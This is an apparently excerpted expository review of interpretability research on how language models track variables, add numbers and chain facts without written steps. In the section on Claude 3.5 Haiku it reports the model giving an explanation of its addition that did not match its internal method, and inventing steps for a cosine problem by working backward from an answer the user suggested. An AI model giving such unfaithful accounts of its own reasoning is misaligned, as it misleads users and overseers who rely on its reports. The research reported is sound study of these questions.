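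The numbers in the last row are about six times as large as the Fibonacci numbers after the same number of rounds. To separate the effect of size from that of familiarity, the experimenter can also compare each of them with a Fibonacci number three or four places later, which has about as many digits. A sequence that starts from small values such as 2 and 5 may appear in a published list, so pairs of random two-digit numbers would be safer.

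Changing the start makes it much harder to recall the answer itself, but a model could still recall Fibonacci numbers and use them. After n rounds from 2 and 5, the value is

2 × F(n − 1) + 5 × F(n),

so for n = 10 it is 2 × 34 + 5 × 55 = 343. This takes only two multiplications and one addition, whatever n is. A model that had stored F(82) and F(83) could get the 18-digit number in the table that way, although two exact multiplications of numbers that long are still a lot to do internally.

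One way to block this shortcut is to halve every even sum. Starting from 2 and 5, the list continues 7, 6, 13, 19, 16, 35, 51, 43, and the Fibonacci numbers no longer help in any obvious way. The new rule also adds a check to each round, which could itself lower accuracy, so any drop would need to be compared with results on a familiar program that also checks for even numbers, such as the Collatz rule.

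A program can also look familiar but compute something else if the prompt redefines its symbols. The prompts in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) contain the rules of a small programming language, in some cases with the meanings of familiar operators swapped, so that + subtracts and − adds. The models had to judge whether a program is valid, which is easier than giving its output. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) presents a benchmark for the same general ability to follow rules given in the prompt, and concludes that models rely on their priors instead.

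In a Fibonacci program, this disguise works as a test only for an even number of rounds. If + means minus, the loop produces 0, 1, −1, 2, −3, 5, −8 and so on, the Fibonacci numbers with alternating signs. After ten rounds the correct output is −55, and a model that ignores the new rule will answer 55. After 83 rounds the output is 99194853094755497 with or without the swap.

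## A small transformer trained to follow variable assignments

Testing a model's outputs can show whether it follows a program, but reveals little about how it keeps track of the variables. Millière suggested that GPT had improvised a memory from its attention heads, but outsiders couldn't inspect its internals to check. Wu and colleagues instead trained a small transformer on a task that requires such a memory, then looked for the memory inside it.

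### Sixteen assignments and a question

Every program in the task has 17 lines. Each of the first 16 sets a variable to a digit or to an earlier variable, and the last line names the variable whose value the model has to give. This is a shortened example:

```
m = 3
k = m
b = 8
q = b
d = b
z = q
#z:
```

To answer, the model has to make three hops, from `z` to `q`, from `q` to `b` and from `b` to 8. The lines for `m`, `k` and `d` are distractors. `m` and `k` form a separate chain, and `d` branches off the chain that leads to the answer.

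A generator produced half a million such programs at random. The first line of each program always contained a digit, because there was no earlier variable to refer to. Each later line had a 30 per cent chance of containing a digit and a 70 per cent chance of referring to an earlier variable. Questions with one, two, three and four hops were equally common. In simpler versions of the task, models used shortcuts, such as giving the value at the end of the longest chain. Wu and colleagues therefore made the generator favour long chains, so that most programs contained several of them.

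The model resembles GPT-2. It has 12 layers with 8 attention heads each and 37.8 million parameters, less than a four-thousandth as many as GPT-3. It was trained for 15 passes over 450,000 of the programs and on no other text. On 49,000 programs left out of training, its final accuracy was more than 99.9 per cent. The answer is a single digit straight after the colon, so the model has to compute it in one forward pass, without written steps. Wu and colleagues also trained a model without a tenth of the letter-digit combinations, and it was about as accurate when those combinations appeared in the test.

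### Guessing, a rule of thumb and a method

During the first 800 training steps, the model learned only that the answer is a digit. It was right about 12 per cent of the time, hardly better than picking one of ten digits at random.

Accuracy on these questions, which have ten possible answers, then jumped to 56 per cent and stayed there for thousands of steps. The model reached this score without following chains, by giving the digit on line 1 or, less often, the digit on line 2. This works well because long chains tend to start near the top of the program. When the answer was on line 1, the model was right more than 90 per cent of the time. It also did better on long chains than on one-hop questions, whose answer can be on any line, although one-hop questions would be the easiest for a model that followed the links.

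The second jump raised accuracy to 99 per cent. Wu and colleagues date this phase from step 34,000 to the end of training at step 105,400. The model now handled chains of every length, wherever the digit was. Six training runs with different random seeds all went through the same three phases.

Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, offer an explanation of why such a method appears late and suddenly. Early in training, most corrections to the weights come from frequent, easy patterns, such as where the equals signs go. Attention heads settle on those tokens. The correction that would teach a head to attend to the right variable is proportional to the attention it already gives that variable, which is roughly

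e^−(score of the easy token − score of the right variable).

If the scores differ by 5, this is less than 1 per cent, so the head learns the right link very slowly. Once the model makes few errors on the easy patterns, attention to them weakens and the head can learn the link quickly. Zhao and Du observed this sequence in a small transformer trained on assignments and additions. It only loosely fits the delay that Wu and colleagues found, because their model spent the second phase on a rule about line numbers rather than on punctuation.

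### Replacing one vector at a time

High accuracy on new programs is good evidence that the transformer learned a general method, but it doesn't show what the method is, so Wu and colleagues used patching to find out.

The experimenter copies the program above and changes the third line to `b = 5`. The model answers 8 to the original and 5 to the copy. The experimenter first runs the copy and saves the vector at every token position and layer, then runs the original, replacing the vector at one position and layer with the saved one. The remaining layers run as usual. If the answer changes to 5, later layers used the value stored at that spot. If it stays 8, either the value wasn't there or later layers no longer used it from that spot, perhaps because a head had already copied it elsewhere. Repeating this for every position and layer shows where the value is at each stage.

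A simpler method is to train a second network, called a probe, to decode the value from a vector. This can show that the vector contains the information, but not that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, give the analogy of block letters thrown into a pond. A good enough instrument might work out the word from the ripples, even though the pond makes no use of the word. Patching shows that the model's answer depends on the information in the vector.

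For the chain `b = 8`, `q = b`, `z = q`, the map shows the value starting at the 8. Around layers 7 and 8 it is at the `b` in `q = b`, and soon afterwards at the `q` in `z = q`. By layer 10 it has reached the `z` in the question. The model then moves it to the colon and produces the answer there.

Wu and colleagues also patched individual attention heads to see which ones carry the value. One head in layer 6 handles the first hop, with a secondary contribution from another in layer 7. Three heads in layers 7, 8 and 9 handle the second and third hops, and three in layer 11 move the value to the colon. The layer 8 head works on both the second and third hops, so the model doesn't have a separate head for each hop. It seems to store values in much the same form on each line, which lets one head read them at several points in the chain.

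In programs with four hops, patching traced the value only as far as the second link, even though the model answered these correctly too. Perhaps the value reaches the colon by several routes, so patching a single position can miss it because other copies remain intact.

An addressable memory has to store each value with a label. In the vectors that enter layer 6, Wu and colleagues found 10 directions that predict the digit on a line and 26 that predict the name of its variable. They then swapped only the number part or only the name part of these vectors between programs. The swap had the intended effect in 92.17 per cent of cases for the number and 87.08 per cent for the name. The vector at the 8 in `b = 8` therefore holds both "8" and "b", and an experimenter can usually change one without changing the other. Millière had proposed something close to this for GPT.

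Wu and colleagues conclude, however, that the model tracks only the variables it needs, so its memory isn't organized like a computer's. They tried to decode the values of all the variables from the vector at the end of each line, to test whether the model updates a complete table as it goes through the program. Their best probe got only 31 per cent of the assigned values and 9 per cent of the complete tables right.

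The question comes last, and attention heads can't attend to later tokens, so the model must process the earlier lines without information about which variable the question will name. It must therefore look up at least some values that turn out to be irrelevant. It probably keeps each value next to its own line, with no single position holding the whole table.

### The rule of thumb that stayed

The model kept its line-1 rule throughout training. When the answer is on the first line and the chain has two or more hops, the earliest layers move the digit directly to the colon without following the chain. At the end of training, patching the colon at layer 2 still changed the answer in more than 80 per cent of these programs. The line-2 rule faded, and the model came to solve those cases by following the chain.

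Wu and colleagues trained the model on programs of only one length, then tested it on programs of 2 to 25 lines. Accuracy stayed high when the answer was on line 2 or later, but when it was on line 1, accuracy dropped sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. The old rule works only near the training length, yet the model kept using it for line 1 even though it had a better method for every other line.

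A commercial model could contain a similar mixture. GPT might have had attention heads that track variables and still answered a familiar program with a cruder method it had learned earlier.

### From four look-ups to 82 additions

Wu and colleagues showed that a transformer can learn to use its residual stream as addressable memory, but running the Fibonacci loop requires considerably more than that.

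Their model does no arithmetic. The 8 at the start of the chain reaches the end unchanged, whereas every useful round of the Fibonacci loop produces a new number from two old ones. Each link in an assignment program also has its own line, and so a position where the model can store the value. The rounds of the Fibonacci loop have no such positions. The loop also overwrites `a` and `b` each time, so a label such as "the value of `a`" identifies a number only if the model also tracks the round.

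Longer chains may not be much of a problem for the model. The training programs had at most four hops, but Wu and colleagues tested chains of up to 13, and accuracy stayed high when the answer wasn't in the first lines. The longest chains are a weaker test than their length suggests. If those programs had the usual 16 assignments, a chain of 13 leaves only three lines for distractors, so there are few wrong digits to choose from. A chain of eight leaves eight lines for distractors and is still twice as long as any in training.

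Eight hops are hard to fit into layers 6 to 9 at one hop per layer, so the model may merge links instead, in a way Zhao and Du describe. Once the position of `z = q` has copied in what `q` refers to, a later layer can go directly from there to `b`. If every line does this at once, the distance covered doubles with each layer, and four layers are enough for 16 hops. Merging would also explain why one head is used for two different hops, but Wu and colleagues don't report a test of it, so it remains a guess. Merging look-ups is easier than merging rounds of Fibonacci, because the merged look-up is only another pointer, while merging Fibonacci rounds requires multiplying large numbers.

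The training also matters. This model was trained only on assignment programs, with nearly seven million presentations in all, and it still relied on a rule of thumb for a long stretch of training. GPT was trained on text that included programs among many other kinds of material, and it could usually predict the next token of a program without executing the program. Researchers have examined several pretrained models, which can help show whether training on such text produces a similar memory.

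### Look-ups in models trained on ordinary text

Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, studied LLaMA-13B, a Meta model from early 2023. They specified how the components that retrieve a variable's value should behave when the input changes, then ran an automatic search for components that fit. The search selected one MLP and 9 of the model's roughly 1,600 attention heads. The same components served several arithmetic tasks, so a model trained on ordinary text had developed shared machinery for fetching the numbers, which is a separate step from calculating with them.

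*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) found that language models use something like labels to link related items. Suppose a text says that Anna lives in Oslo and Ben lives in Rome. According to the paper, the model adds one vector, called a binding ID, to its representations of Anna and Oslo, and a different one to those of Ben and Rome. When asked where Anna lives, it picks the city with the same ID as Anna. If the researchers replace the representation of Oslo with that of Lima from another text, the model answers Lima. If they swap the positions of the two cities' representations, the answer doesn't change, because the IDs move with the cities. IDs taken from one task also worked in a different one.

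Later work suggests that these labels are less tidy. According to the review of earlier research in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026), a study from 2024 concluded that models number the pairs in the order in which they appear. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested this on nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They used patching with two texts:

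- Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

They took the vector at the last position of the second text, just before the model retrieves the answer, and put it into the first. The new answer depends on what the vector contains:

| What the vector contains | Answer to the first text after patching |
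|---|---|
| The place in the list (second) | jam |
| The name in the question (Ann) | ale |
| A pointer to the answer itself (pie) | pie |

The models used all three kinds of information: the place in the list, the name and the pointer. In lists of 20 pairs, the place largely determined the answer near the beginning and the end. In the middle, the models relied more on the name and the pointer. The place accounted for only about 20 per cent of the answers there, and many of the others came from neighbouring pairs. A mathematical model that combines all three reproduced the language models' next-token probabilities with 95 per cent agreement.

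These language models sometimes retrieve a neighbouring value instead of the one they need because they encode its position only roughly. A computer reading from memory does not make this kind of mistake. One wrong look-up in a short list may not matter much, but in a long calculation the error carries into every later value.

How much a model relies on position rather than name also depends on its training. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) reports that models trained on both images and text rely more on matching names than their text-only counterparts do. In a controlled experiment, adding images to the training data shifted a model from the fragile position-based method to the more robust name-based one.

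Models of similar size can also differ in the components they use. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) tested three models in the one-billion-parameter class on naming the city that goes with a given person. In OLMo, switching off a group of heads that attend to the previous token lowered accuracy by 32 percentage points. In Pythia, switching off a different group lowered accuracy from 49.0 to 32.8 per cent. The search found no specific circuit in OLMoE. Even with everything switched on, Pythia was wrong about half the time on a task that needs only one look-up. The circuit that Wu and colleagues mapped is one solution among several, and small pretrained models may have only an unreliable version of any of them.

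### Why varied data favours a general method

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) examines what kind of training leads a network to look things up by label rather than rely on rules of thumb. They trained small networks on patterns of arbitrary tokens. A network should complete "sun tree" with "sun" after the example "dog cat dog", and with "tree" after "dog cat cat". Li and Webb then changed only the part of the network's internal state that encodes which pattern applies, and measured how often the answer switched to the one the other pattern requires. A high rate means that the network represents the pattern separately from the tokens.

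Networks trained on 200 examples almost never switched their answer, while those trained on 100,000 or more always did. The answer switched 98 per cent of the time when each word could appear in either role, but almost never when every word had only one role throughout training. Accuracy on ordinary test questions still stayed near 100 per cent in the second case, because the networks had learned which words go with which role and could answer the questions from that alone.

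In real code, any variable name can go with almost any value, which favours learning a general method for looking up variables. But the same numbers usually follow the Fibonacci loop, so a model can predict them by association. If the result carries over, training on ordinary code would teach a model to remember variables fairly well but do little to teach it to run this particular loop. Li and Webb caution that it is unclear how such effects operate in large models trained on mixed data.

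A plain MLP, which has no attention and receives the whole text at once, reached a switching rate of 100 per cent in all five runs, though it needed about twice as many training steps as a transformer. Attention heads, which Millière's hypothesis relies on, may therefore be a convenient way to build such a mechanism, but not the only one.

### Whether this counts as symbolic computation

The experiment by Wu and colleagues also bears on an older dispute in cognitive science. Classicists hold that thinking applies rules to symbols, whatever the symbols stand for. Anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry", and classicists explain this by a single rule with two slots. Connectionists try to explain thought with networks that have no built-in symbols or slots. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that such a network either fails to account for these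 abilities or succeeds by implementing a classical system, in which case the network is only the hardware.

The assignment task is a fair test of the first half of the dilemma, because a variable can hold any value. The transformer learned to handle variables without a built-in operation for them. In their 2026 review, Millière and Buckner call this a clear case of computation that doesn't depend on the specific variables or values. They are less certain that it amounts to inference by a logical rule, which would depend on whether the internal representations have a language-like format and whether the mechanism works as reliably in new circumstances as a built-in rule would. Millière co-wrote both the experiment's paper and the review, so the review isn't independent, although it leaves the main question open.

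Critics have disputed a similar claim about another network. In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported that a transformer they had trained on many small artificial languages matched people in combining familiar words in new ways. According to Millière and Buckner, Goodale and Mascarenhas replied that the model failed on trivial variations of structures it had learned. On this view, it was doing sophisticated pattern matching and had no real rules.

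The same objection applies in part to Wu and colleagues' model. A rule-following interpreter works the same way whether a program has 13 lines or 16, but this model's performance depends on program length when the answer is on line 1. When the answer is on other lines, the model coped with new lengths and with far longer chains than it had trained on, which is hard to explain by pattern matching alone. A classicist can reasonably say that the model follows a rule but also relies on a faulty shortcut. People with bad habits are usually still said to follow rules, and whether the model counts as a symbolic system depends on how much reliability the definition requires.

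If the model does have a rule, the second half of the dilemma applies, and the network merely implements a classical system. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) rejects this conclusion too. It reports implicit symbolic structure in a wide range of networks, which counts against eliminating symbols from theories of thought, but it argues that networks implement symbol systems only approximately, so the classical description is incomplete. The swaps of names and numbers fit this view, since they worked in most cases but not all. Millière and Buckner add that an approximate description of a mechanism is still useful if it predicts what the network will do with new inputs.

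In models trained on ordinary text, other learned knowledge can also interfere with a general mechanism. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that language models can develop a circuit for syllogisms that works regardless of subject matter, but that knowledge stored elsewhere in the model can override it when the valid conclusion is false. If something similar happens with programs, a model could have heads that track `a` and `b` correctly and still answer 55 when the loop starts from 2 and 5.

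## How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers and links two facts

Each round of the Fibonacci loop has to fetch two numbers and add them. The small transformer that Wu and colleagues trained shows how attention heads can fetch a value, but its task didn't involve addition. The most detailed evidence on addition comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude and can inspect its weights. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, arrives at individual answers. One prompt asks for 36 + 59, and another asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Haiku answers 95 and Austin immediately, without writing out any steps.

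### A readable stand-in for the model

Patching works best when researchers already have an idea of what to look for. Lindsey and colleagues wanted a method that could also reveal steps nobody had thought of. A single neuron in the MLPs often responds to several unrelated things, so instead of examining the neurons directly, they trained a second network to imitate the MLPs using 30 million artificial neurons, which they call features. They trained it to reproduce what the MLPs add to the residual stream while keeping few features active at a time, about 235 per token on average.

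Many features respond to one recognizable thing, such as Texas or a number that ends in 6. The researchers name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. The replacement model is the original model with features in place of its MLPs.

An attribution graph is a diagram of how the features influenced each other on one particular prompt, from the input tokens to the output token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, set up the replacement model so that these influences simply add up. Each arrow in the graph has a strength:

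strength = activity of the source feature × weight of the connection.

The input to a feature is the sum of the strengths of all the arrows that lead to it. For example, if a "Texas" feature has an activity of 4 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has a weight of 0.5, the arrow between them has a strength of 2. A graph can contain millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so software removes the unimportant parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and reduces the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20 per cent. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

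Even the full graph leaves a good deal unexplained. For Haiku, the features reproduce the MLPs' outputs with an error of about 22 per cent. The researchers add the missing part back as "error nodes", which make the replacement model's output match the original's exactly but have no interpretation. Without this correction, the replacement for a smaller 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had excluded prompts on which the original was very confident, so the test prompts were fairly hard.

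The graph also takes the attention patterns from the original model as given. It shows that a head copied something from an earlier token, but not why the head attended to that token. For a program made of variable assignments, the graph could show that the answer came from the 8 in `b = 8`, but not how the model found that line, which is the most interesting part.

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from those prompts. They treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by strengthening or suppressing features in Haiku itself. Outsiders can't repeat these tests because Haiku's weights are not public. However, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations have replicated and extended the method, according to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the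 insides of open-weight models.

### Two paths to 95

Given `calc: 36+59=`, Haiku works on the size of the sum and on its last digit at the same time:

| | Features for the two numbers | Features for the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Size | One is near 36, the other near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | One ends in 6, the other in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |

Of the numbers that end in 5, 95 is the closest to the estimate of 92. The estimate is off by 3, but with the last digit fixed, any estimate less than 5 away from the true sum leads to the right answer. This method doesn't need a separate carry, because a good enough estimate already includes the extra ten from 6 + 9. The full graph also has a path of medium precision, between the rough estimate and the exact last digit.

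The last-digit path depends on memory. Haiku has a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and this feature promotes sums that end in 5. In effect, the model has memorized the addition table for single digits, as most people have. Recall and calculation are hard to separate even in a sum this small, because Haiku recalls a few simple facts and combines them into an answer it doesn't need to have stored.

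The look-up features are there for a mathematical reason. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Suppose a single feature had to recognize every pair of numbers whose sum is 5. It would need to respond to 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 but not to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. This is impossible, because both pairs of sums contain the same four numbers:

input(1 + 4) + input(2 + 3) = input(1 + 3) + input(2 + 4).

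If both inputs on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be too. The model therefore needs features for particular combinations, such as 1 + 4, before it can compute a feature for "the sum is 5". So even adding two single digits takes more than one sequential step.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the two paths by setting groups of features to the negative of their normal activity. Doing this to the features for "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit path but left the estimate of about 92 mostly intact. Haiku confidently answered 98, which has the right first digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for the approximate sizes of the two numbers did not affect the last-digit path. This is good evidence that the paths are separate in Haiku and not only in the replacement model. The exact answers are less predictable. Going by the first result, suppressing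 "ends in 9" should give 92, because 6 + 6 = 12, but Haiku answered 91.

The same look-up feature is also active in texts without a plus sign. One is a citation of the journal *Polymer*, whose volume 36 appeared in 1995. To predict the year, Haiku in effect adds 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. Different contexts can therefore trigger the same addition machinery in Haiku, and a program that contains `a + b` could plausibly be one of them.

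### Rules of thumb and clock faces

Other researchers have described arithmetic in open-weight models in two different ways. Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, call it a "bag of heuristics". They used causal tests to find the parts of several models that matter for arithmetic, then examined the individual neurons. Many of these neurons follow a narrow rule. For example, a neuron may become active when an input number or the result lies in a certain range or has certain digits, and then promote answers that fit.

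One neuron in layer 30 mostly promotes the tokens 5, 005 and 05, and Nikankin and colleagues classify it partly as a rule for results from 4 to 6. But the ten tokens it promotes most also include 948 and 891, so this neuron alone would not reliably identify the answer. The model gets the right answer because many imperfect rules support it at once. Ameisen and colleagues found similar rules in Haiku and also saw how they build on each other, with look-up features leading to features for the sum.

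The other account starts with how models represent numbers. Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, and Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that part of this representation is periodic, as if each number were a position on several clock faces. On a face with T marks, the number n is at the angle

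angle(n) = 360° × n / T.

To add two numbers, the model can add their angles. On a face with 10 marks, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. These add up to 540°, which is 180° after subtracting a full turn, the position of 5. On a face with 100 marks, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, which add up to 342°, the position of 95.

The model needs more than the face with 100 marks because it can't read that face precisely. The marks are only 3.6° apart, so a slight error turns 95 into 94 or 96. The marks on the face with 10 are 36° apart and much easier to distinguish. Faces with 2 and 5 marks also help, because they show that the sum is odd and divisible by 5. On all of these faces, 95 and 195 fall on the same mark, so the model also needs a measure of overall size.

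To test whether models use these periodic components, Zhou and colleagues removed some of them from the internal activations, which made the models' predictions worse. The MLPs mainly used the slowly varying components to estimate the size of the answer, while the attention heads mainly used the rapidly varying ones for properties such as whether the answer is odd or even. A model trained from scratch on addition used only the slowly varying components and was less accurate. The other models had therefore learned a useful way to represent numbers from training on ordinary text.

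Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three medium-sized models. They described each model's representation of a number as a straight line for the number's size combined with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, which gives a shape like a helix. When the researchers kept only this part of the representation, the models could still do much of their addition.

The two accounts are partly compatible, because one describes how models represent numbers and the other describes what individual neurons do with them. A neuron that promotes sums ending in 5 may be responding to one position on the clock face with 10 marks. Haiku's separate paths for the sum's size and last digit also resemble a coarse reading and a precise one. However, some of Haiku's features, such as those for sums that begin with 9 or 95, do not fit the clock account.

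Researchers still disagree about how orderly the process is. Adding angles is one procedure that works for every pair of numbers, whereas a collection of rules may have gaps. Ameisen and colleagues' results slightly favour the rules, because they found several partial answers in Haiku and no single procedure that produces the sum. But their method is designed to break the model's activity into separate features. They acknowledge that it may not divide the calculation in the simplest way, and that some features may be artefacts of the periodic representation.

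### How Haiku explained its answer

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku for 36 + 59 in a chat, then asked how it got 95. Haiku replied that it added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for this answer had the same kinds of features as the graph for the shorter prompt, with one path for the size of the sum and another for its last digit.

Lindsey and colleagues propose that models learn to add and to explain addition in different ways. Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, which usually describe the method taught in schools. It learned to add because training adjusted its weights until the answers came out right, which did not require its method to match its explanation.

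The graph is incomplete, so some part of Haiku could calculate a carry that the graph doesn't show. But Haiku's statement isn't evidence of a carry, because Haiku would probably have written the same explanation whatever method it had used. For the same reason, a model's report that it ran a loop 83 times isn't evidence that it did. A made-up reason from ChatGPT had already led Plant to distrust such reports. In Haiku's case, researchers could compare the report with a partial record of the calculation.

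The steps that a model writes before its answer can also be invented. In one test, the prompt asked Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5 and mentioned that the user had got 4. Haiku can't calculate this cosine internally. The graph showed that it divided the suggested answer by 5 and presented the result, a plausible 0.8, as the cosine. When the researchers suggested a different answer, Haiku's reasoning led to that one instead. When they asked about the square root of 0.64, Haiku did carry out the calculation it reported, working out that the root of 64 is 8 whatever answer they suggested.

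### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

The prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" can be answered in two hops, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Haiku could also answer it in one hop. Dallas and Austin appear together in many texts, so the model might have learned to continue a sentence about Dallas and a capital with "Austin" without using the state.

In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, the word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital. The Texas features and the capital-naming features together activate "say Austin". The graph also has direct arrows from Dallas to Austin, so Haiku uses the two-hop route through Texas and a shortcut at the same time.

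Lindsey and colleagues then changed these features in Haiku itself:

| Change | What happened |
|---|---|
| Suppress Dallas | The Texas features weakened, and Haiku named other state capitals |
| Suppress "say a capital" | Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital |
| Replace Texas with California | Haiku answered Sacramento |

To get the features for California, they ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. They could also swap in features for places that are not US states, although these sometimes had to be stronger to change the answer.

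The answer "Austin" is weak evidence that Haiku took two hops, because one hop could also produce it. Replacing the features for the state distinguishes the two routes. If Haiku had used only a direct association between Dallas and Austin, this would not have changed the answer, since the prompt still mentioned Dallas. Suppressing features is a weaker test, because a damaged model can give a wrong answer for many reasons. Damage is much less likely to make it name the capital of the state that the researchers substituted.

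The replacement doesn't show how much each route contributed to the original answer. The researchers had to suppress Texas and activate California, and a strong enough change may override a shortcut that normally contributes a lot to the answer. A single success also doesn't show how often models can link facts this way.

Haiku recalls a stored fact at each step, first that Dallas is in Texas and then, using that result, that Austin is the capital of Texas.

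### Unwritten results of arithmetic

Haiku can also use a calculated result in a further step. It correctly completed the Python line `assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==` with 27. Features for 4 + 5 pushed the model towards writing 9, but other features detected that the expression continued, and the 9 became an input to the multiplication. This is the closest case in the paper to a round of the Fibonacci loop, where each sum becomes part of the next one.

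In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues followed a longer calculation in a larger model, using a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each token in the vocabulary, the lens finds the direction in the residual stream that makes the model more likely to write that token now or later, on average over a thousand texts. Researchers can then list the tokens that the vector at any layer points towards, including many the model never writes.

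Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered `calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =` with 49. The paper reports that the lens showed both intermediate results, which the model didn't write out, in the order that the expression requires. First, 21 reached the top of the list about 71 per cent of the way through the layers, followed by 42 about 8 per cent of the layers later and 49 in the final layers. Patching confirmed that the calculation depended on these values at those depths.

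All three numbers started to rise in the list together, well before 21 reached the top, so the model may have worked on them partly in parallel.

A model can also calculate while it writes something unrelated. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a test in which Claude had to copy a sentence about a painting while internally working out 3² − 2. The lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". Neither number appeared in Claude's output.

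The paper also addresses a weakness in the Dallas experiment. The features for California might have contained some information about Sacramento, in which case replacing the state would have partly replaced the answer too. Gurnee and colleagues used similar prompts, including one about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider", and when they replaced it with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Replacing the intermediate item, here the animal, took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the layers than replacing the answer directly. That is hard to explain if the replacement worked only because the intermediate item contained the answer.

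Across 50 two-hop prompts, such an exchange produced the predicted answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In the other cases, the models may have used another route, or the lens may not have fully captured the intermediate item.

The evidence for numbers is more mixed. In another test, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged countries, months, animals and number words in simple prompts, and the exchanges worked poorly for number words. They suggest that the model may calculate with small numbers in a part of its activity that the lens doesn't cover, or may represent them in a form that doesn't match the lens's directions. The lens also works only for single tokens, so it could show 21 but not the 50th Fibonacci number, 12586269025, which takes several tokens.

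Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position, except those for tokens the model was about to write. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, this hurt performance much more when the model had to answer directly than when it wrote out its steps. That makes sense if the lens shows a working memory that the model needs less once it has written down its intermediate results.

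### From one sum to eighty-two

These experiments make it more plausible that a language model can do several operations on small numbers internally. Computing the 83rd Fibonacci number requires much more, even if the model follows the loop perfectly.

Haiku's method for 36 + 59 doesn't extend easily to long numbers. It works because the model needs to estimate the sum only to within 5. In the last useful addition of the Fibonacci loop, the sum has 17 digits, so an estimate that close would have to get almost every digit right, which is no easier than adding exactly. A model could split the numbers into short blocks and use Haiku's method on each, but it would then need to carry between blocks, and the graph for 36 + 59 contains no such step. The largest clock face that Kantamneni and Tegmark used has 100 marks, so it doesn't solve the problem either.

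Depth also limits how many operations a model can do in sequence. In the Opus example, the second intermediate result appeared later than the first by about 8 per cent of the model's layers. At that rate, a model that used all its layers could do about 12 operations. This is a rough estimate from a single prompt, and a model might do some operations faster or merge several into one. But the loop needs 82 additions, and the numbers in the Opus prompt were tiny. In Haiku, almost none of the features represented the complete sum of even two short numbers until the last layers, which leaves few layers for another addition.

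Each sum would also have to be almost perfectly reliable. If a model gets any one addition right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets all 82 right with probability

p⁸².

This is about 44 per cent when p is 0.99 and 1.5 per cent when p is 0.95. Rough rules that usually agree can be good enough for a single sum and still fail almost every time in a long chain. A model might do better if it checked its work, but checking would need further layers.

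Transformers can be trained to add long numbers exactly. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, describe a transformer that adds numbers of a given length. They worked out its whole procedure, checked it against rare cases and found no way for it to fail. But their model does only one addition and writes the result into its output, so it never has to pass a sum to a second addition in a later layer.

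## Current models made to answer without written steps

Claude 3.5 Haiku linked two facts to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, but one example can't show how often models succeed at this or how many facts they can link. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, measured both in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026) by making models answer immediately, without a chain of thought.

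### The element with Tesla's age

Greenblatt's questions require a model to recall one fact and use it to find another. One asks for the element whose atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla was born in July 1856 and died in January 1943, so he was 86, and element 86 is radon. A model that only subtracted the years would get 87 and answer francium.

Hardly any text connects Tesla with radon, so a model is unlikely to have stored the whole answer, as it might have for Dallas and Austin. A model that understood only that the number is somebody's age at death could narrow the 118 elements down to a few dozen, and by guessing among them it would be right perhaps 3 per cent of the time.

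| Model | Two hops, per cent correct | Three hops, per cent correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 60 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 31 | 7 |

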